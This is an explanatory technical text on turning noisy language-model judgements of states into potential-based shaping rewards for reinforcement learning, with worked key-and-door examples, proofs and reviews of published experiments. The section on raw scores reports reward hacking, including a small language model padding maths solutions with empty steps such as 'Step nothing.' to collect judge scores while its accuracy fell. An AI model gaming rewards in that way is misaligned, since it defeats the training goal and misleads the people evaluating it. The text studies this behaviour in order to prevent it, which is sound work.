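# Turning Noisy Language-Model Judgements of States into Potential-Based Shaping Rewards

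## What is a potential-based shaping term, and what can a language model supply?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds rewards, chosen by the designer, that guide the agent before it first solves the task. In potential-based reward shaping, the designer assigns a number, the potential, to each situation the agent can be in and bases the added rewards on changes in that number. These rewards do not change the best way of doing the task. Designers have usually written the potential by hand, which requires knowledge of the task. More recently, researchers have taken it from language models, which can judge from a description how close a situation is to a goal. These judgements vary from call to call and some are wrong, so turning them into a potential takes several steps.

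### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. It picks an action, which leads to a new state and a reward. This setup is called a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for picking the action in each state.

In the running example, an agent must pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal behind it. If we ignore the walking in between, the task has the states "no key", "key held" and "door open", plus a terminal state, the goal, where the episode (one attempt at the task) ends. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else.

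This is a sparse reward. It is easy to specify but slow to learn from, because every attempt that misses the goal earns zero, so the agent gets no hint about which actions were useful. A person would solve MiniGrid's DoorKey-6x6, a grid version of the key-and-door task, in well under a minute. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, typically takes around 500,000 steps to learn it, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026).

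The discount factor γ is a number, at most 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. An agent in "no key" that makes no mistakes collects its reward of 1 on the third step. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 when the agent is in "no key". The return is the discounted sum of all rewards in an episode, and the agent's aim is to maximize the expected return.

The value of a state, V\*(s), is the expected return from that state under the best policy. It is 0.81 for "no key", 0.9 for "key held" and 1 for "door open". The action value, Q\*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the agent can also wait, which uses a step without changing the state. In "no key", picking up the key has an action value of 0.81, and waiting has an action value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. An optimal policy takes the action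 with the highest Q\* in every state, so here it picks up the key.

### The shaping term and its cancellation

Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the designer adds to the ordinary reward the shaping term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a language model rates progress in the example's three states as 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the designer uses these scores as potentials and sets the terminal goal's potential to 0.

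| Move | Task reward | Calculation of F | F | F discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key → key held | 0 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| key held → door open | 0 | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.207 |
| door open → goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.567 |

The last column adds up to −0.1, which is minus the potential of the first state. The potentials 0.4 and 0.7 cancel out.

They drop out for any potential and any route. Let an episode pass through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ with task rewards r₁, …, rₙ, and let G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ be its ordinary return. The return with shaping is

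G′ = [r₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[rₙ + γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second, once multiplied by γ, contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens to Φ(s₂) and to every potential up to Φ(sₙ₋₁). What remains is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ).

If the last term is zero, shaping changes the return of every episode that starts in s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so whichever policy had the highest expected return before still has it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result, called policy invariance, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a kind of converse. If the designer knows nothing further about the environment, adding anything other than a potential difference to the reward may make a worse policy look optimal. Adding the model's score as a raw bonus,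 with nothing subtracted, carries this risk.

The result holds under three conditions.

- The potential must be bounded, so that in a task without an end (and with γ below 1) the leftover γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing as n grows.
- The γ in the shaping term must be the discount factor that the learner itself uses, because otherwise the neighbouring terms do not cancel.
- The potential must be zero at every state where an episode stops, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) otherwise depends on where and when the agent finishes, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out.

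None of these conditions concerns accuracy. The model may score "door open" below "no key", or score at random, and the optimal policies stay where they were. Hounwanou and colleagues illustrate this on a three-state task with four different potentials, one of them deliberately hostile and up to 20 times the size of the task reward; the best policy came out the same each time. (One of their rows also shows the third condition at work. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return fell from 0.9 to 0.71, a drop of 0.19 where the formula with a zero ending predicts a drop of 1. The figures fit only if the terminal state kept its potential of 1, which leaves 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 uncancelled. It did no harm there. With two endings of different potential it can.)

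The same cancellation works from any state onwards. Start the sum at s with a first action a, and what remains is −Φ(s), so the optimal action values merely shift:

Q\*(s, a) with shaping = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

In "no key", the value of picking up the key falls from 0.81 to 0.71 and the value of waiting falls from 0.729 to 0.629, so the gap between them stays at 0.081. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* that Φ(s) cannot change which action is best because it does not depend on the action.

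### Why a good potential speeds learning and a bad one slows it

Policy invariance means that shaping does not change which policies are best, but shaping can still change how long an agent takes to find one. Although shaping cancels out of every return, it helps during learning because the agent has not yet seen the whole sum.

Q-learning, the textbook algorithm, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After each step it moves one entry some way towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate at the next state:

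Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate and the bracket is the error in the old estimate. Start the key-and-door agent with a table of zeros and no shaping. On its first successful episode the only entry that changes is the last one, for walking from "door open" to the goal. The second success passes some of that on to opening the door, and only the third reaches picking up the key. Until then the agent has no reason to prefer the key to standing still. With shaping, the first time the agent picks up the key the bracket is 0.26, and the first time it waits the bracket is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01. After a single try of each, it prefers the key.

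Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, made this exact by comparing two Q-learners, one that starts from some table Q₀ and receives shaping terms, and one that starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping. If both learners receive the same sequence of experiences, corresponding entries in their tables change by the same amount at every step.

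The proof is by induction. At the start neither table has changed, so the changes are equal. Suppose they are still equal at some later step. The first learner's bracket contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because the designer adds it to the reward. The second learner's bracket contains the same two terms because its estimates at s′ all include an extra Φ(s′) and the entry it subtracts includes an extra Φ(s). The extra Φ(s′) is the same for every action, so it adds exactly Φ(s′) to the maximum. The brackets are therefore equal, and so are the next changes.

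The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action available in s. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values behaves identically on both tables. Nearly every rule in use works this way, including the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, and ε-greedy, which does the same except for an occasional random action.

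So a potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is. In the example, shaping with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 is the same as starting an unshaped agent with value estimates of 0.1 for every action in "no key", 0.4 for every action in "key held" and 0.7 for every action in "door open". The agent follows the guess if it rises along the way to the goal, but has to unlearn it first if it falls.

If the scores are reversed, giving potentials of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, picking up the key earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.34 and waiting earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.07. A greedy agent with a learning rate of 1 that has tried each action once then prefers to wait. Each further wait lowers its estimate for waiting, first to −0.133, then to about −0.19. The estimate falls below −0.34 only after the sixth further wait, and the agent then returns to the key. The optimal action values under this potential are 0.11 for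 the key and 0.029 for waiting, so the agent will eventually learn to prefer the key. In a task with thousands of states, this may take much longer than the training budget allows, so a bad enough potential can in practice do as much damage as a wrong objective.

A good potential can also fail if the agent's starting value estimates are too high or too low. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when an agent must find a goal region, starting estimates below the true values can make the first discovery of the goal take time exponential in the number of states and actions, while optimistic estimates keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the most favourable case, a potential equal to V\*. Every optimal action then has a shaped reward of zero,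 and every other action has a negative one. (In the key-and-door task, picking up the key gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and waiting gives −0.081.) On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose value table started at zero learned fast, though it took a while to settle. Agents whose tables started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested how the quality of the guess affects learning. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a door, using a potential learned from a model's comparisons of images of the scene. In one experiment they replaced the model's answers with the correct ones and randomly flipped a chosen share of them. More accurate answers generally led to faster learning, with gains visible from 60% correct upwards. The arm still learned the task when every answer was wrong.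 It even did better than an arm without shaping, which the theory above does not predict. They tentatively suggest that the misdirected potential at least made the arm explore more.

If shaping only sets the starting values, a designer could enter them in the table directly, as Wiewiora recommends when the states are few and discrete. But most current agents store their estimates in a neural network, and there is no simple way to initialize a network to output a chosen value for each state. Adding a shaping term to the reward works with any learner, including those that use neural networks.

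### What the model supplies, and why its answers vary

The proof requires one number per state, which can come from any source, and a language model can supply it in several ways. Hounwanou and colleagues prompted a model with a subgoal and a caption (a text describing the state) and asked for a progress score from 0 to 1. Müller and Kudenko's robot experiments used preference labels, for which a model that reads images was given two and chose the one closer to the goal. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods: asking a model to write code that computes the potential, to compare stretches of behaviour, or to suggest goals against which to measure the current state.

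The scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 in the running example are progress scores and poor estimates of the true values, which are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The description "the agent holds the key; the door is locked" omits both the discount factor and the number of steps to the door, so a model that reads it could hardly estimate the values better. The scores are still useful because they rise in the right order, and by enough that every step forward earns a positive total (0.26, 0.23 and, with the task reward included, 0.30).

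The harder problem is that the model will not give a state the same score every time. The shaping terms cancel only if the number subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the number added when it arrived, and calling the model again does not guarantee this.

One cause is sampling. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder then usually draws one token at random (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). If "0.4" and "0.5" are both likely continuations, both will turn up over repeated runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three models the same judging tasks three times with identical prompts. When asked which of two chatbot conversations was better, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the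 pairs.

Designers can switch off the random draw by setting the temperature, which controls how random it is, to zero. This removes most of the variation, but some remains because servers process many requests together. The grouping affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these differences can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. A repeatable answer is also not necessarily a better one. On a summary-checking benchmark, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that switching sampling off slightly lowered the models' accuracy against human labels, though by less than a percentage point and by no more than the spread between runs.

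Rewording the prompt can also change the answer, even when the question stays the same. For example, a prompt may open with "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge", two of the variants that *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) catalogues. *JudgeSense* (2026) proposes a score for this effect, where a value below 0.8 means that rewording alone flips more than one verdict in five. It also notes that a plain count of flips overstates the effect, because some verdicts would have changed if the identical prompt had been repeated.

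When a model compares two options, their order also affects its judgement. In *FiRE* (2026), a benchmark for ranking machine translations, more than 30% of the models' judgements on English-to-Chinese pairs changed when the two candidates swapped places. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, even for a single model. On 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer shown. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, the same model chose the second option in 273 of the 329 comparisons that showed an order effect.

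All of these studies had models judge pieces of text. The robot experiments suggest that judging states of a task is no easier, at least for small models that read images. Müller and Kudenko showed one such model, Ovis2, every pair from a set of 100 images in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the second image about half the time. Ovis2 picked it at least 80% of the time on all four tasks. Repeating the same question helps against sampling noise but not against this kind of bias.

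Converting such answers into a potential takes six steps. The designer first chooses which states to ask about and how to describe them, often grouping raw states that share a description. The designer then chooses the type of question, such as a comparison or a progress score. The next three steps are to combine repeated and conflicting answers into one number per state, scale those numbers to suit the task's reward, with zero at terminal states, and store them so that a state has the same potential on every visit. If there are too many states to ask about individually, the last step is distillation, where the designer trains a small network on the model's answers and uses it to supply the potential.

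## Why pay differences of the scores instead of the scores themselves?

Adding a language model's scores directly to the reward is the simplest option, but it often fails because an agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. Rewarding the differences between scores prevents this. However, several published methods use a difference that departs slightly from the exact shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and small departures can matter.

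### Waiting beside an open door

Once the key-and-door agent has opened the door, it can either enter the goal, for the task reward of 1, or wait. As before, the scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 (for the open door), the goal has potential 0, and γ is 0.9.

Suppose the agent receives, as a raw bonus at each step, the score of the state it reaches. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting beside the open door yields 0.7 on the first step, 0.63 on the second, 0.567 on the third and so on, for a total of 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7. Entering yields only 1, because the bonuses stop when the agent finishes. The best policy is therefore to stand beside the door forever. This happens without any error in the model's scores, which rise all the way to the door. Even an extra bonus of 1 for reaching the goal would only raise the total for entering to 2.

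With the exact shaping term, each wait earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.07, so waiting forever earns a discounted total of −0.7. Entering earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Entering is therefore better by 1, as it was before the designer added anything.

Shrinking the raw bonus by multiplying it by a weight w can also work. Waiting is then worth 7w, so entering is better when w is below 1/7. But with γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 70w, so w has to be below 1/70. The safe weight also depends on the scores and the task reward, so the designer has to find it by trial and error, and a very small bonus gives little guidance. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two kinds of shaping on a humanoid robot and found that potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster but were much less sensitive to their scale.

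Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an older version of the problem. A designer rewards a robot footballer for getting the ball, and the rewards for touching it add up to more than the reward for scoring.

The same thing happens when the agent is a language model. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to solve maths problems. It earned a reward for a correct final answer and, after every reasoning step, a score from a second network that judged whether the step was right. The model learned to write more steps. In one example, it padded its solution with lines such as "Step nothing.", which still scored 0.13, and reached a total score of 146. The scoring network rated the empty steps far lower than the real ones, but any step with a positive score raises the total if nothing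 is subtracted. The model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%, while adding the raw scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists meaningless repetition among the common ways models exploit such rewards.

Giving each bonus only once stops the accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that the bonus can still do harm, because the agent may change its route to collect it. Suppose a side door lets the agent reach the goal from "no key" in two steps instead of three. The short route is worth 0.9 and the route with the key 0.81. A single bonus of 0.4 for picking up the key raises the longer route to 1.21, so the agent fetches a key it does not need. Exact shaping would lower the value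 of both routes by 0.1, so the short route would remain better.

### Differences with the wrong discount factor

Suppose the designer computes the difference with a discount factor γ₁ while the learner uses γ. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) gives

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is the exact shaping term, which cancels over an episode as before. The rest is a small raw bonus with weight γ₁ − γ, so a mismatched difference can change the best policy in the same way as any other raw bonus.

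The most common case is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ₁ = 1 and the leftover is (1 − γ)Φ(s′). In "door open" the leftover is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 per step, which cancels the −0.07 that exact shaping gives for waiting. The table shows the discounted total for waiting forever and for entering at once, with the original task reward and with a smaller one of 0.5.

| Added reward | Wait forever | Enter, task reward 1 | Enter, task reward 0.5 |
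|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raw bonus Φ(s′) | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exact shaping γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The goal's potential is 0, so the choice of γ₁ doesn't affect the reward for entering, which is the same under the plain difference as under exact shaping. But waiting now earns 0 instead of a penalty. With a task reward of 0.5, entering earns −0.2, so the agent stays outside. With a task reward of 1, it still enters, but waiting one step first lowers its return by only 0.03, compared with 0.1 in the original task and under exact shaping.

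For any γ₁, the leftover adds Φ(s)(γ₁ − γ)/(1 − γ) to the value of waiting forever in state s. For the plain difference, this equals Φ(s) for every γ below 1. The error doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1, because the leftover per step gets smaller but the learner gives more weight to future steps, and the two effects cancel exactly. The leftover is zero only when γ equals 1, and then the plain difference is the exact shaping term.

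*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on progress scores for robot manipulation, reaches the same conclusion about plain differences. It calls the problem the "Semantic Trap", in which the agent moves quickly to a state where the task looks nearly finished and stays there.

If γ₁ is smaller than γ, the leftover is negative and penalizes the agent for being in promising states. This can happen if a designer leaves the discount at 0.99 in the shaping code and later sets the learner's to 0.999. Staying in a state forever then subtracts an extra nine times its potential from the return, so a long path through highly scored states can give a lower return than staying at the start.

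In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately mismatch the discount factors, using γ in the difference and a smaller factor, γρ, in the return. This leaves a bonus of γ(1 − ρ)Φ(s′) for reaching good states early. They state that this gives up policy invariance.

### Clipping, dropping negatives and subtracting the mean

Training code may alter a correctly computed difference before the learner receives it. The designer can test whether the cancellation survives by letting the agent drop the key, which undoes its progress. Under exact shaping, picking up the key earns 0.26 and dropping it earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.31. With the second reward discounted by 0.9, the round trip earns 0.26 − 0.279 = −0.019, so the agent gains nothing from it.

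A designer who wants to reward progress without punishing setbacks may replace every negative shaping term with zero. Picking up the key then earns 0.26 and dropping it earns zero. An agent that repeats this forever earns 0.26 every second step, for a discounted total of 0.26/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.37. Going straight to the goal earns 0.26 for the key, 0.207 for the door and 0.81 for the task reward, or about 1.28. The best policy is therefore to pick up and drop the key forever, even with the full task reward of 1.

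Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

One fix is to reward only progress beyond the best score so far in the episode. The agent then gets a reward for picking up the key only once, however often it drops the key and picks it up again. This limits the total bonus, but the bonus behaves like the one-time milestone bonus above and can still change the agent's route. Noisy scores can also break this method. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) describes how a model that misrecognizes an object can return a score that is far too high. The agent then gets no reward for real progress until its score exceeds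 the false one. To reduce this problem, the paper smooths the scores over a sliding window of, for example, five steps. It also limits the model's influence by using these rewards only to train the initial value estimates, for less than 0.5% of the training steps.

**Clipping.** Limiting each shaping term to a fixed range can break the cancellation too, because a large loss may lose more to the limit than the small gains that led up to it. Suppose the agent in "door open" can start over, which returns it to "no key" in one step. Under exact shaping this earns 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.61, and the whole loop of key, door and starting over loses 0.027. If the designer clips every shaping term to between −0.25 and 0.25, the gains hardly change (0.25 and 0.23), but the loss shrinks to 0.25. The loop now earns 0.25 + 0.207 − 0.2025 = 0.2545, and repeating it forever is worth about 0.94. With a task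 reward of 0.5, finishing is worth only 0.66, so the agent keeps starting over. (With a task reward of 1, finishing is worth 1.06 and still wins.)

The designer can avoid this by clipping the scores before taking the difference. A clipped score is still one fixed number per state, so it is a valid potential and the shaping terms still cancel. Clipping the difference is harmless only if the limits are wide enough that no shaping term ever reaches them.

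Some training code subtracts a running mean of recent rewards from every reward. This keeps the ranking of policies unchanged if the mean is constant and all episodes have the same length, because every return then shifts by the same amount. If the agent can decide when the episode ends, the subtraction acts as a fixed bonus or penalty for each step. For example, an agent that has been waiting by the open door for some time has a mean reward of about −0.07, so the subtraction adds 0.07 to each reward. Waiting now earns 0, while entering with a task reward of 0.5 earns 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.07 = −0.13. The agent therefore does better by waiting, which is the problem exact shaping was meant to remove. If the mean is positive, each step instead carries a penalty, which favours any quick way to end the episode, including failure.

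Gao and colleagues tried relatives of these adjustments on their maths model, applying them to the raw scores.

| Reward added to the reward for a correct answer | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 30.58% |
| Raw scores | 11.16% after one pass |
| Raw scores, normalized | 29.66% after two passes, 12.36% after five |
| Raw scores minus a threshold, capped at zero | 30.30% |
| Differences between neighbouring steps | 30.68% |
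| Threshold and differences combined | 31.44% |

Normalizing delayed the collapse without preventing it. This fits the argument above, since a step that scores above average still earns something each time the model repeats it. Capping the scores at zero made padding worthless, because an extra step could at best earn nothing. Differences also prevented the collapse, though they ran the other way from a shaping term: each step earned its own score minus the next step's. The sum leaves only the score of the first step, so padding cannot increase it. (The model chooses its first step, so a preference for high-scoring openings remains and this version is not policy-invariant.)

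In these results, using score differences mainly helped by preventing damage. The best combination beat training on correct answers alone by less than one percentage point, for one small model. The scores also measured whether steps were correct, which is not quite the same as measuring progress.

### When the difference is the only reward

Policy invariance means that shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the task reward. Without a task reward, exact shaping terms give every policy that starts in s₀ the same return, −Φ(s₀), so in the long run the agent cannot learn from them which policy is better.

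A method that learns from differences alone therefore depends on a departure from exact shaping. For the plain difference, the leftover derived above gives a return of

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The bracketed term is the return from using the raw scores as rewards. If the episode never ends, plain differences and raw scores therefore rank all policies identically, although the differences may be easier to learn from.

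Raw scores and plain differences have different effects when an episode ends and the final state keeps its score. The plain difference then gives the same return as if the agent had stayed in the final state forever and kept collecting its score, which removes the penalty for finishing. Suppose the model scores the goal at 1 and the agent's current state at 0.7. With raw scores alone, the agent earns 1 for entering the goal and 7 for waiting. With plain differences alone, it earns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for entering and 0 for waiting, so it enters.

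Score differences can replace a task reward only if the model scores the goal above every state where the agent might stop. If it scores the open door at 0.9 and the goal at 0.8, entering gives a reward of −0.1 and the agent stays outside. If the differences were added to a task reward as exact potential-based shaping, the same error would only slow learning. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses differences alone, so its method again depends on accurate scores. Its experiments also required a penalty for each step to stop the agent from exploiting the reward, with differences as well as with raw scores.

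### The case for raw scores

For many tasks, nobody has written a reward. A designer may be able to describe "fold the towel neatly" in words but have no program that detects a neatly folded towel. Exact shaping cannot help there, while raw scores can both define the task and guide the agent. RL-VLM-F, which uses a learned score directly as the reward, was designed for this purpose. When Müller and Kudenko compared it with exact shaping, they added its scores to an existing task reward, which is a different use. Used that way, it did about as well as exact shaping on two robot tasks and misled the learner on three.

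Raw scores can also give a stronger signal if they are accurate and the agent keeps receiving them after it reaches the goal. Suppose the episode continues after the agent enters the goal, and each step there gives a score of 1. Entering at once returns 1 from the task and 10 from the scores, for a total of 11. Waiting one step first returns 0.7 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.6. The delay therefore reduces the return by 0.4, four times as much as in the original task. With exact shaping, the reduction stays at 0.1 however good the scores are. A larger gap is easier to detect when the learner's value estimates are noisy.

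The robot tasks just mentioned meet half of this condition, since their episodes run for a fixed number of steps and the arm can stay at the goal. Delaying the end of an episode therefore cannot explain the three failures, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to wrong answers from the model. However, the evidence that raw scores work better than differences when the model is accurate is weak. In simulated robot control, Lin and colleagues found that raw scores beat differences mainly when the scores came from their weaker language models.

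Exact shaping has no effect on the usual form of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models. GRPO makes a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces each one according to how far its total reward is above or below the group's average. Exact shaping shifts every total by the same −Φ(s₀), so these differences stay the same. If all the attempts fail, their totals are equal and the learner gets no signal, with or without shaping. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, calculate that a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail every attempt in 66% of groups of eight.

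They therefore use undiscounted differences in potential as the reward and keep the potential of the final state, so that an attempt earns 1 if it passes, plus 0.25 times its final progress. Failed attempts that got further now earn more, so the learner can prefer them. Any attempt that passes still earns more than any that fails, but a policy that sometimes passes can earn less on average than one that never does. For example, a policy that passes one time in ten and otherwise makes no progress earns 0.125 on average, while one that never passes but always gets 60% of the way earns 0.15. Hu and colleagues accept this change of objective deliberately, and their progress scores come from a program that checks the work against a known correct answer. If the scores came from a language model instead, the model's errors would become part of the objective.

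## Which states should the model be asked about?

In the running example, the model scored only three states because the example left out walking. With walking included, "no key" covers every position the agent can take before it picks up the key. Even the small four-room grid in one of the experiments below has 104 positions, and a robot arm has infinitely many. Asking about each one takes many queries or is impossible, so designers usually ask about groups of states.

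### One potential per description

A state abstraction is a rule d that assigns a description d(s) to each raw state s. The model scores the descriptions, and every raw state takes the score of its description:

Φ(s) = score(d(s)).

Raw states with the same description form one abstract state and have the same potential.

This Φ is still a function of the raw state, because s determines d(s) and d(s) determines the score. The shaping terms therefore cancel as before, even if the grouping is bad. Suppose the descriptions don't mention the door, so that "key held" and "door open" are both described as "the agent holds the key" and both score 0.4. With γ = 0.9, opening the door earns a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04, the same as waiting, so the shaping gives the agent no hint that it should open the door. But the optimal action values both fall by the same 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5 for opening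 and from 0.81 to 0.41 for waiting, so opening is still better by 0.09.

The grouping applies only to the potential. The learner still sees the raw state and can learn different actions for states that share a score. If it saw only the description, it couldn't tell a locked door from an open one and might be unable to learn the best policy.

Terminal states need separate treatment. If the goal is one cell of a room and the model scores the whole room, the goal gets the room's score unless the designer's code sets it to zero. The rule d must also return the same description on every visit to a state, which Hounwanou and colleagues assume in their proof. A program that fills in a template meets this requirement, but a second language model writing the descriptions may word the same state in two ways, and the state may then get two scores.

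### What the agent loses inside a group

When the agent moves between two states of the same group, the shaping term is

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ.

With γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.7, this is −0.007 per step. Over 100 steps the discounted total is −0.7 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about −0.44.

This penalty doesn't increase the total loss from delay. If the agent wanders for 100 steps behind the open door before it enters the goal, the discounted task reward falls from 1 to 0.37, a loss of 0.63 with or without shaping. Without shaping, the agent can learn about this loss only by reaching the goal, whereas with shaping it receives 0.44 of the 0.63 as penalties while it wanders.

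Within a group, a step towards the goal and a step away from it both earn −0.007, so the agent has to search as if there were no shaping. It gets a hint about direction only when it crosses into another group. A move from a group with potential 0.4 to one with 0.7 earns 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.293, about 40 times the size of the −0.007 penalty.

A simple model shows roughly how much group size matters. Suppose the goal is 20 steps down a corridor, with a wall behind the start, and the agent at first steps forwards or backwards at random. It needs 20² = 400 steps on average to reach the goal. Now divide the corridor into four equal groups with rising scores, and suppose the agent learns each stretch as soon as it has crossed it and never drifts back. Each stretch is 5 steps long and takes 5² = 25 steps on average, for a total of 100.

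| Groups the model must score | Steps per group | Average search, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 400 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 4 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

Real learners need to cross a stretch several times to learn it, so these totals are too low. But doubling the number of groups still roughly halves the search while doubling the number of descriptions the model has to score.

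Smaller groups are also harder for the model to put in the right order. With 20 groups and scores from 0 to 1, neighbouring groups differ by about 0.05, so a model that scores the same group 0.4 on one call and 0.5 on the next can't order neighbours reliably. Each reversed pair penalizes the agent for moving forwards. With four groups the gaps are about 0.25, which leaves more room for error. There is therefore little point in dividing the states more finely than the model can distinguish.

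### Captions and images

For a simulated task, the description is usually a caption that a program fills in from the simulator's variables, such as "The agent holds the key. The door is locked." Two yes-or-no facts allow at most four captions, however large the grid is.

A hand-written caption leaves out whatever its designer didn't think of. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) includes a task called Household, which enlarges the key-and-door task and also requires the robot to charge itself. If the designer reuses the caption above, charging doesn't change the caption, so it earns no shaping reward, even with a better language model. But a caption that includes every variable, such as coordinates or the colour of the walls, splits the groups needlessly and gives the model irrelevant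 reasons to change its score.

Positions are particularly hard to put into words. Bhambri and colleagues described a 3-by-3 maze to the model as three rows of words (the middle row was "key wall unseen") plus the direction the agent was facing. They acknowledge that spatial relationships are difficult to describe in text and that this gets harder as the environment grows.

If the groups correspond to subgoals that a model has written itself, a program must also recognize when the agent has reached each subgoal. In a pilot by Hounwanou and colleagues, a model wrote plans for DoorKey with steps such as "Turn left to face east again", while the program looked for phrases like "pick up" and "unlock the door". The phrases never matched the plans, and the agent didn't advance past the first subgoal in any of three training runs of 30,000 steps each. The pilot ran without shaping because scoring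 states with a 14-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. If it had used a potential based on completed subgoals, every state would have fallen into a single group.

Müller and Kudenko's robot experiments used a model that compares images, so they didn't have to translate states into words or decide which facts a caption should mention. But a still image doesn't show how fast an object is moving or whether a robot's battery is charged. Almost every position of an arm also produces a different picture, so states don't fall into groups that share an image. The designer then needs distillation to extend the model's answers to images it has never judged.

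### Potentials from a plan

Bhambri and colleagues compared a very fine abstraction with a coarse one. In both cases a language model wrote a plan for a simplified version of the task, and the plan determined the potential.

The fine version keeps every state and every basic action, such as "turn left", and removes only the randomness from the environment. The plan is a list of state–action pairs, and each of those pairs receives a potential. The coarse version replaces the state with a list of true-or-false facts, such as "holding the key". The plan is a sequence of subgoals, and a state's potential is the number of them that the agent has achieved. Household has a 15-by-15 grid and three true-or-false facts in its state, which gives up to 1,800 raw states. Counting achieved subgoals reduces these to six levels, from zero to five.

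The models rarely produced valid plans made of basic actions. Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku and Llama 3 8B) tried three small grid tasks, and only two of the twelve combinations of model and task produced a valid plan, both in an empty room. The researchers then added a verifier, a program that checks whether each action is possible in the current state. When the model proposed an impossible action, such as picking up a key it wasn't facing, the verifier rejected it and prompted the model again. With the verifier, all four models crossed the empty room, but only GPT-3.5 solved DoorKey. The others repeated actions that were possible but useless until they ran out of attempts.

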